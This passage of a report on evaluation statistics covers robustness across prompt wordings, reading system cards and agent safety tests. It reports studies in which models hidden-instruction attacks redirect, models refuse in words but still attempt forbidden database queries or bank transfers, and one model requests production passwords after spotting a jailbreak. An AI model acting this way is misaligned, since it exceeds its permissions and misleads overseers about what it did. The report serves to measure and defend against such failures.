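The same choice applies to the questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a particular benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions it represents. If only the 100 questions in the invented example matter, the question term drops out of the standard error, which falls from 3.9 points to 1.8 for ten presentations. Most claims about deployed models concern questions that aren't in the test, so the larger figure is usually the right one.

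### Testing a difference between presentations

Using the same questions in every presentation makes the average score less precise but comparisons between presentations more precise. Suppose the tester compares two of the ten presentations, with 100 questions in each. The standard error of the difference is 6.3 points if the questions are different, because one set may be easier. Using the same questions cancels out their difficulty and reduces the standard error to 4.0 points.

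To make a paired comparison, the tester subtracts one result from the other on each question and analyses the differences, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for comparing two models. Suppose *b* questions are right only in the first presentation and *c* only in the second, out of *n*. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then:

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

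In Atta-Duncan's test of percentages, 44 of 1,000 answers changed from right to wrong and 42 changed from wrong to right. The net loss is 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.9, so its 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 2.0 points.

Averaging several answers to each question makes the comparison more sensitive. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how far apart two models' scores must be on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be statistically significant. If both score around 50%, they must differ by about 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. Averaging over answers helps more in a paired comparison than it does with an average score, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between questions.

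A test that finds no significant difference between two presentations may have been too small to detect one. In an *equivalence test*, the tester decides in advance on the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and concludes that the scores match only if the whole interval lies within that limit. Atta-Duncan's result would pass with a limit of 3 points and fail with a limit of 1. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines equivalence tests with paired comparisons and a check on two samples from the same unchanged model, where the method should find no difference.

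The same study warns against counting paraphrases of one question as independent evidence. If a model hasn't learned a fact, it will probably fail most paraphrases of a question about it. The study therefore estimates the standard error by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. In the invented example, with ten presentations of each of 100 questions, this gives a standard error of about 3.6 points, whereas treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives 1.4. Resampling questions leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of paraphrases. Including it raises the total to 3.9.

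Comparing many presentations also produces false alarms. Twenty presentations make 190 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about nine or ten false differences even if all the presentations were equally hard. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired test to more than two models and corrects for the number of comparisons. The same method works for comparing one model's scores across several presentations.

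A presentation distorts a comparison between two models only if it suits one better than the other. Messing estimated the size of this effect for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on 89 command-line tasks. Here the presentation was the *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. Differences in how well a harness suited each model shifted scores with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

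Anand's formula for the smallest detectable difference is 1.96√(2σ²), where σ² is the error variance of each model's score. If the harness were the only source of error, two models tested with one harness would have to differ by about 9.7 points for the difference to be detectable, however many tasks the test had. The leaderboard's published intervals, which count only variation between reruns, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also included variation between tasks and harnesses, no pair remained separate.

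### The worst case

An average can be a poor guide to a safeguard, because an attacker needs only one presentation that works. Suppose a safeguard fails on 2% of harmful requests in each of 20 presentations. The share of requests that get through in at least one presentation depends on how much the failures overlap:

| Pattern of failures | Requests that get through at least once |
|---|---|
| The same requests fail in every presentation | 2% |
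| 5% of requests are weak points, and each fails 40% of the time | 5% |
| Failures are independent | 33% |
| No request fails in more than one presentation | 40% |

The third figure is 1 − 0.98²⁰. The average failure rate is 2% in every row, so a tester can't use it to distinguish a fairly safe system from one that an attacker can beat a third of the time. To do that, the tester has to send the same requests in all 20 presentations and count how many requests fail at least once. A design with different requests in each presentation gave the most precise average in the earlier example, but it can't measure how much the failures overlap.

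Some requests would also get through if the tester sent them 20 times in a single presentation. An attacker who can retry benefits whether or not the presentation changes, so the tester should also report how many requests get through with repetition alone.

Evidence from ordinary questions suggests that failures overlap only partly. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models. Rewording usually changed average accuracy by 5 points or less, but a model's results conflicted between wordings on up to 47% of questions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the number of distinct answers kept rising as the researchers added paraphrases, up to the maximum of five.

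Besides average accuracy, Faghih and colleagues report two measures also used in REST: the share of questions a model gets right in every version and the share it gets right in at least one. The share right in every version is the one to use for claims about reliability. The share right in at least one is closer to a limit on what the model can do, but guessing can inflate it on multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses at random 20 times on each four-option question will get 99.7% of the questions right at least once.

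Adding wordings can lower but never raise the share of problems a model answers correctly in every wording, and can raise but never lower the share it answers correctly in at least one. These shares can therefore be compared between two models only if both were tested on the same number of wordings, and preferably the same ones.

Faulty paraphrases also distort a worst-case figure more than an average. People who checked about 1,250 of Faghih and colleagues' paraphrases agreed that 92 to 98% of them, depending on the dataset, kept the original meaning. If 4% of paraphrases change the meaning, about 18% of questions with five paraphrases will have at least one that does. The tester should therefore read the paraphrases that produced the failures before reporting the worst case.

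For users who can't switch presentations, the relevant figure is the average score in the worst one. Someone who can only use the tax assistant by voice, for example, gets its voice performance on every request. When a tester picks the worst of many paraphrases, however, the lowest score is probably too low, because it is partly due to bad luck. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed when the evaluation conditions changed. The lowest-ranked prompt could change for the same reason. Testing the lowest-scoring paraphrase again on new questions gives a fairer estimate.

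### Reducing the cost

Testing 100 templates on every question costs 100 times as much as testing one. Maia Polo and colleagues introduced PromptEval in 2024 to estimate the results from a small fraction of the runs. It uses a simple form of the item response model:

*P*(correct) = σ(θ − β)

Here θ describes how well the template works, and β describes how hard the question is. PromptEval selects pairs of templates and questions so that each template and each question appears about equally often. It then fits θ and β to the results for those pairs and predicts the results for the rest. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates with about as many model queries as it takes to run two templates on every question.

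A tester can use the distribution to report more than an average. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reporting the 5th percentile for users who know little about prompting and the 95th for experts. These extremes took more runs to estimate than the median, which often needed only 200.

PromptEval's formula assumes that a better template helps on every question. It therefore can't represent a question that the model fails only in one particular template, and such questions largely determine how much failures overlap. PromptEval works for estimating averages and percentiles, but a tester who needs the worst case for each request still has to run the model on each presentation.

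Later methods save effort in different places:

- Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, estimate how many rewordings a test needs for a meaningful result, so the tester can stop there.
- *N²* (2025) fills in missing results from similar models and tasks, whereas PromptEval treats each model and task separately.
- *QuEst* (2025) reduces the cost of grading. It combines a few grades from an expensive judge model with many from a cheap one, and can estimate percentiles as well as averages.
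- Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use past results to choose the most informative questions. Their method gave intervals as narrow as random selection did with up to five times as many questions. It doesn't choose presentations, so a tester would have to apply it within each one.

Very rare failures still take many attempts to measure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) generates large numbers of problems from templates to estimate how often a model gets them wrong. For some models and templates, failures were so rare that the researchers found none within their budget. A tester who finds no failures can report only an upper limit on the failure rate, which is about 0.3% after 1,000 independent attempts.

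## Judging whether a published evaluation covers the deployed use

Most people who rely on an evaluation didn't run it. They read a *system card* or *model card*, a developer's report on a model and its tests, and decide whether the results apply to their own product. Someone choosing a model for the Kenyan tax assistant would look for tests with photographs, Swahili and voice messages. If the card reports only tests in typed English, its scores may be accurate but still leave out much of how people use the assistant.

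### Finding the right report and the right claim

Developers often publish separate reports for different products. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists one report for the voice model GPT-Live-1.1 and another for the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.6. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has one for Gemini 4 Argon and another for Gemini 3.8 Audio. A buyer of a voice product needs the report for the voice model and for any other model that the voice model passes work to.

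Outside tests also support only the claims they were designed to test. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the model before release. According to METR (2026), this was a preliminary evaluation of whether AI was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR relied mainly on difficult, long tasks and did not try to assess the model's alignment. The evaluation therefore provides no evidence about refusals, in English or any other language.

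A model can do well on one evaluation and poorly on another because the two measure different behavior. Anthropic's announcement calls Opus 5.5 its best model yet on an automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it had the lowest refusal rate of the models compared for malicious requests when working as an agent, taking actions as well as answering. A company worried about the model overstepping its instructions would look first at the audit, while one worried about customers using it to write malware would look at the refusal rate.

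The reader also has to check which configuration the testers used. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening when OpenAI's separate biological classifiers were switched off. With all production safeguards on, every version refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an update that refused every request even without the classifiers. The early version's results therefore don't describe the model that OpenAI released, although SecureBio would not have found the weakness by testing only the full product.

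Even a product's standing instructions can change which of two models scores higher on a test. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) summarizes a test of whether a model acknowledges other political views. Through the developer interface, with no added instructions, the rate fell from 45.7% for Sonnet 5 to 41.4% for Sonnet 5.5. On claude.ai, where the instructions ask for even-handedness, it rose from 52.9% to 60.2%.

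### What the newest reports cover

The table shows what a reader learns from the overviews of three recent reports: the executive summary for Claude Opus 5.5, the chapter headings of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and the highlights and headings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The highlights come from a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.2 Astra |
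|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities** | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI research | CBRN weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement |
| **Agents and the model's own conduct** | Coding, computer use, hidden instructions | Cheating, overreach, loss of control | Agent tasks, unreported obstacles, evasion of monitoring |
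| **Modality named in safety tests** | Computer use | None | Real-time models |
| **Language named for weapons, hacking or safeguard tests** | None | None | None |
| **Form of the results** | Mostly comparisons with earlier Claude models | Assessments against capability thresholds | Mostly comparisons with GPT-6 Astra |

None of these three overviews makes clear whether the dangerous-capability tests went beyond English text. The description of each test may give the language, so an overview that names none doesn't show that testing was only in English, though it can't support a claim about other languages. The Frontier Model Forum warns that English-only tests may understate what a model can do.

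Published evaluations usually group safety tests by type of harm, so a reader who wants to know which languages were tested has to search each section. Anthropic's system card from June 2026, for example, divides its safeguard tests into subjects such as child safety, self-harm and elections, and separates single requests from longer conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for images and agents, but the images section is at most one page long, while the section on challenging prompts is about three. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) keeps the same division for GPT-6.1 Terra.

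Published evaluations can cover capabilities more widely than safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 lists multilingual and multimodal work among its capability tests, and the company publishes exam scores by language, but these tests are not evidence about refusals.

### Results given only as changes

Readers learn little from a claim that a new model is "comparable" to the last one unless they have the earlier score. The Opus 5.5 executive summary describes most safeguard results this way, but Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives some of the underlying figures. On single requests that could reinforce disordered eating, Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses 95.64% of the time through the developer interface, compared with 96.89% for Opus 5. The drop is only 1.25 percentage points, but the rate of harmful responses rose by 40%, from 3.11% to 4.36%. On claude.ai, the difference was within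 the margin of error.

Small declines can also add up across releases. If each of four releases scored 1.25 points lower than the one before, every report could fairly describe its model as close to the previous one, even though the total loss would be 5 points.

A ranking has a similar weakness because it depends on which models are compared. Anthropic gave its models 61 harmful coding requests, ten times each. Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the time, less often than Haiku 5.5 (84.3%) or Sonnet 5.5 (85.2%) but much more often than the older Haiku 4.5 (66.6%). The 81.0% is more useful to a customer than the rank because it means the model failed to refuse about one harmful request in five. Anthropic ran this test without the extra safeguards in its products, so the failure rate in the customer's own use may be lower.

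OpenAI's highlights for GPT-6.2 Astra report similar results to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, more signs of evaluation awareness, and a drop in resistance to jailbreaks that led the company to adjust what the model refuses. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores indicate lost ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve and the challenge grows. The point about misleading tests follows directly from the highlights, since an unchanged score is weaker evidence of unchanged behaviour in use if the newer model more often recognises a test. The claim that the challenge grows is a judgement about future risk.

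### What a separate image score can show

OpenAI's image safety tests use requests that combine text with a picture. In the card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reports the share of responses that were "not unsafe" and describes the results as generally on par with those of the model's predecessors. This score estimates how often the model responds safely to requests like those in the test set. If the set and the grading stay the same, comparing scores can also show whether a new model does better than an old one.

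Comparing a model's scores on separate sets of text and image requests can't show whether the pictures made it less safe. Suppose a model responds safely to 99% of the text requests and 95% of the image requests. The image set may contain more borderline cases, or concentrate on subjects the model handles badly in any form. Equal scores would be just as hard to interpret, because an easier image set could hide a weakness. To isolate the effect of the image, the developer would have to send each request in both forms, with the text version describing everything relevant in the picture.

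Some image requests have no exact text equivalent. For example, a photograph of someone's injured arm may reveal more than any description the tester writes. In those cases, the image score is still the best evidence of how the model handles photographs, and the developer should report it separately rather than subtract it from the text score.

The grading also needs checking. When OpenAI's staff read the GPT-5.2 failures on images about self-harm, they found that the grader had wrongly marked some responses as unsafe, and they concluded that the model met the requirements for launch. The published score therefore understated the model's safety, and a reader who compared it with the text score would have mistaken some grading errors for an effect of images.

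### Weighting the results by use

Suppose a developer knows how often a product fails in each form, and how much of its use takes that form:

| Form of the request | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 60% | 1% | 0.6 points |
| Text in other languages | 30% | 2% | 0.6 points |
| Images | 10% | 5% | 0.5 points |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **1.7%** |

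A report based on English text alone would give a failure rate of 1%, which implies 10,000 failures per million requests instead of the actual 17,000. Images make up 10% of use but account for 29% of the failures. If images rose to 20% of use and English text fell by the same amount, the overall failure rate would rise from 1.7% to 2.1% without any change in the model.

The categories must not overlap. A photographed letter in Hindi belongs to both of the last two rows, and it may fail more often than the rate in either row, because two changes of form can cause more failures together than either does alone. The developer should give such combinations their own row once they are common enough to matter.

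The weights also have to describe the same kind of requests as the failure rates. If the rates come from harmful requests, each weight should be a form's share of harmful requests, which attackers may send in whatever form works best. Suppose half of the harmful requests arrive as images, 30% as English text and 20% as text in other languages. With the same three failure rates, the product fails on 3.2% of them.

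When one form is untested, the reader can still calculate a range. In the example, English and other languages contribute 1.2 percentage points. If nothing is known about images, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 11.2%. The upper end is unlikely, but the reported results don't rule it out. If images were only 1% of use, leaving them untested would add at most one percentage point of uncertainty.

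Outsiders could judge whether an evaluation covers a product's actual use if they had published figures on that use, but the reports seldom include them. Anthropic's summaries for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 list the kinds of input the models accept (text, images and dictated speech, which Anthropic counts as text), but not how often people use each one. Its study of values in real conversations sampled 20 languages equally, so it doesn't show how common each one is in actual use either. Even a test based on real use may not match its proportions. Anthropic based 600 election requests on patterns in real use, but made half of them harmful, which is surely a far larger share than in ordinary traffic.

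Agents are a partial exception. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a section on forecasting misbehaviour from simulations of the company's own coding traffic. These simulations are closer to actual use than invented tasks are, though OpenAI's engineers may give their agents different work than most customers do. A company with its own product can weight test results more accurately from its own logs than from any developer's report.

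An average over several kinds of agent task can hide the one that matters to a customer. Anthropic measured how often attackers could make Haiku 5.5 follow instructions hidden in the material it was reading. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 7.1% of the time overall:

| What the agent was doing | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Coding | 0.2% |
| Using tools | 4.0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 24.4% |

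A customer whose agent only writes code faces a much smaller risk than the average suggests, while one whose agent operates a computer faces more than three times the average risk. These figures don't include the effect of the extra protections in Anthropic's products. The three rows involve different tasks, so the high figure for computer use may not be caused by the agent reading a screen instead of text.

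### When a model refuses in words and acts anyway

If a chatbot can only reply to users, testers usually just need to check that it refuses to describe a patient's records. If the same model can query the hospital's database, they also need to check whether it ran a query. Models send queries through *tool calls*, which are structured requests that other software carries out.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, count the cases in which a model refuses in words but attempts the forbidden action. They gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including medicine, finance and law. Each field had seven scenarios that asked for forbidden data, most of them with a jailbreak technique, and two that asked for permitted data. The researchers varied three things:

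- **Standing instructions:** neutral, with an added warning to check that each action was authorised, or with added encouragement to use tools
- **User's request:** naming the tool to use or only describing the goal
- **Enforcement:** none, silent monitoring, or software that blocked forbidden calls

The researchers ran every combination three times in February 2026, which gave 13,533 usable runs with forbidden requests and 3,887 with legitimate ones. A program checked each tool call against fixed rules. It also searched the model's final message for a refusal and for personal details that the researchers had planted in the data. The table shows the share of runs with forbidden requests that had each outcome.

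| Model | No forbidden call, neutral / warned | Refused but acted, neutral / warned | Acted and revealed personal data, neutral / warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% / 95% | 2% / 1% | 11% / 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% / 73% | 21% / 7% | 46% / 19% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% / 57% | 4% / 5% | 48% / 33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% / 38% | 4% / 7% | 42% / 32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% / 64% | 8% / 6% | 46% / 22% |
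| GLM-4.7 | 23% / 60% | 7% / 4% | 57% / 31% |

With the warning, the models refused in words but still attempted a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Under the same instructions, Claude attempted a forbidden call in 7% of the runs where it refused in words.

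Models complied openly more often than they refused but acted anyway. A tester who reads only the final message would still catch the runs that revealed personal data. With neutral instructions, 69% of GPT-5.2's runs were unsafe, and the tester would catch 46% of all runs this way, missing about a third of the unsafe ones.

The 219 cases probably overstate how often a model decides to refuse and then acts anyway. The program looked for a refusal in the message after the last tool call, so it might also have counted a model that looked up a record, found it sensitive and then declined to share it. Cartagena and Teixeira consider this less likely when there was only one forbidden call, as in 167 of the cases, but such a lookup needs only one call. The totals also combine all three kinds of enforcement. In a third of the runs, the software blocked forbidden calls, and a model that then said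 "I can't access those records" could count as having refused. However, the program missed some refusals that a judge model detected, which would make the count too low. Reporting the runs without blocking separately, with the order of events, would give a clearer figure.

Claude's 80% should also be interpreted carefully. With neutral instructions, it made no tool call in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, only 11 to 24% avoided a forbidden one, depending on the model. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute Claude's lead mainly to avoiding tools. Making no call is a good response to a forbidden request, but the 80% doesn't show whether Claude also avoids tools when it should use them. Its 648 legitimate runs without a forbidden call don't settle this either, because a model that never used a tool would have the same record.

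Encouraging DeepSeek to use tools raised its share of runs without a forbidden call from 21% to 50%, but it also made fewer calls of every kind, averaging 1.8 per run instead of 3.4. Among runs with at least one call, the improvement was only 8 percentage points, so the overall figures make the gain in safety look larger than it was.

Blocking software had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the study could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points. It did reduce the share of runs that revealed personal data, by 6 to 31 points with neutral instructions. A report on a protected product should therefore give attempts and completed actions separately, because attempts show how much the product depends on its protection.

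### The same request with and without tools

*Mind the GAP* compares words and actions within the same run, so it doesn't show how the models would have answered without tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested this in a simulated bank by giving two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, the same requests and rules with and without a tool for making transfers. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum into several transfers. Each model received 50 requests of each of five kinds in each of three configurations, for a total of 1,500 results. The table shows how often the models broke the rules.

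| Kind of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claimed administrator's authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Llama's perfect compliance in text was a very poor predictor of its behavior with tools. Mistral's results are more mixed, with no increase in violations on baseline or emergency requests. According to the paper's abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but the paper's results show that Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of cases.

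The two conditions also define violations differently. In text, a violation is advice that breaks the rules, and with tools it is a forbidden transfer. Llama couldn't move money in the text condition, so it may have refused some requests there for that reason rather than because of the limit.

Yu and colleagues found that, on the requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%. They conclude that counting only completed harm hides many attempts. The principle is sound, but the tools allowed forbidden transfers in only half of the 100 runs, and 41% is exactly half of 82%. If the 41% counts completed transfers over all 100 runs, the gap results from the test design, and we learn nothing more about Llama from it.

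### Why adding tools is more than a new presentation

Versions of a request with and without a tool usually aren't equivalent, because the tool changes both the information the model receives and the response it should give. The tool's description shows what the system can do, and may suggest that someone has authorised the model to act. The model also has more possible responses. A chatbot asked to transfer $2,000 can only explain the limit, while an agent might check the balance, ask a manager for approval or make the transfer.

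The right response can depend on the surrounding system too. In one run of *Mind the GAP*, Claude recognised a jailbreak and resolved not to help bypass security, but then requested four production passwords, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. Blocking software stopped the request. A single denied request might do little harm in a system with reliable controls, but without them the same call would have exposed the passwords.

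A difference between how a model behaves as a chatbot and as an agent is therefore an effect of the deployment, and at most part of it comes from presentation. A tester could narrow down the cause with three versions of each request. In the first, the model has no tools. In the second, it reads the tool descriptions and writes what it would do next. If its behavior changes between these two, the information in the descriptions is the likely cause. In the third, it can use the tools, so a change from the second version would suggest that the ability to act made the difference.

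The way a request is presented can still affect an agent's actions when its tools stay the same. A tester can check this by giving the agent the same request in English and Swahili, or as text and as a screenshot, and comparing its actions. Cartagena and Teixeira compared requests that named the tool with requests that described only the goal. The rate of forbidden calls differed significantly only for GPT-5.2, which made them about 10 percentage points more often when the request named the tool. Their three sets of standing instructions aren't equivalent presentations, because a warning about authorisation changes how the model is supposed to behave.

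### Questions to put to a report

1. **Which system did the testers use?** The answer should include the model version, standing instructions, reasoning effort, tools and filters. The reader can then compare these with what users receive.
2. **Which languages and modalities did each test cover?** A list of inputs the model accepts doesn't answer this, and neither does a capability score for a safety claim.
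3. **Were the same items used in every form?** If not, the scores can describe each form but can't show what the change of form did.
4. **How many items and attempts lie behind each score?** Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful election requests, which is still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%.
5. **What is the failure rate itself?** A comparison with an earlier model is useful only alongside it.
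6. **Who checked the grading?** The check should cover every language and modality.
7. **What share of use does each result represent?** For a safeguard, the reader should also ask which forms an attacker could choose.
8. **Did the testers count words, attempts or completed actions?** For an agent, a refusal in the final message isn't enough.
9. **What did the testers leave out?** Blocked requests, refusals and failed runs can change a score, especially if they are more common in one form than another.

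A reader who can't get an answer can sometimes run a small test instead. The buyer of the tax assistant could photograph 100 receipts from Kenyan shops and compare the assistant's totals with a person's. Twenty wrong totals would show that photographs are a serious problem. Even if every total is right, the true error rate could still be about 3%, which may be too high for tax returns.
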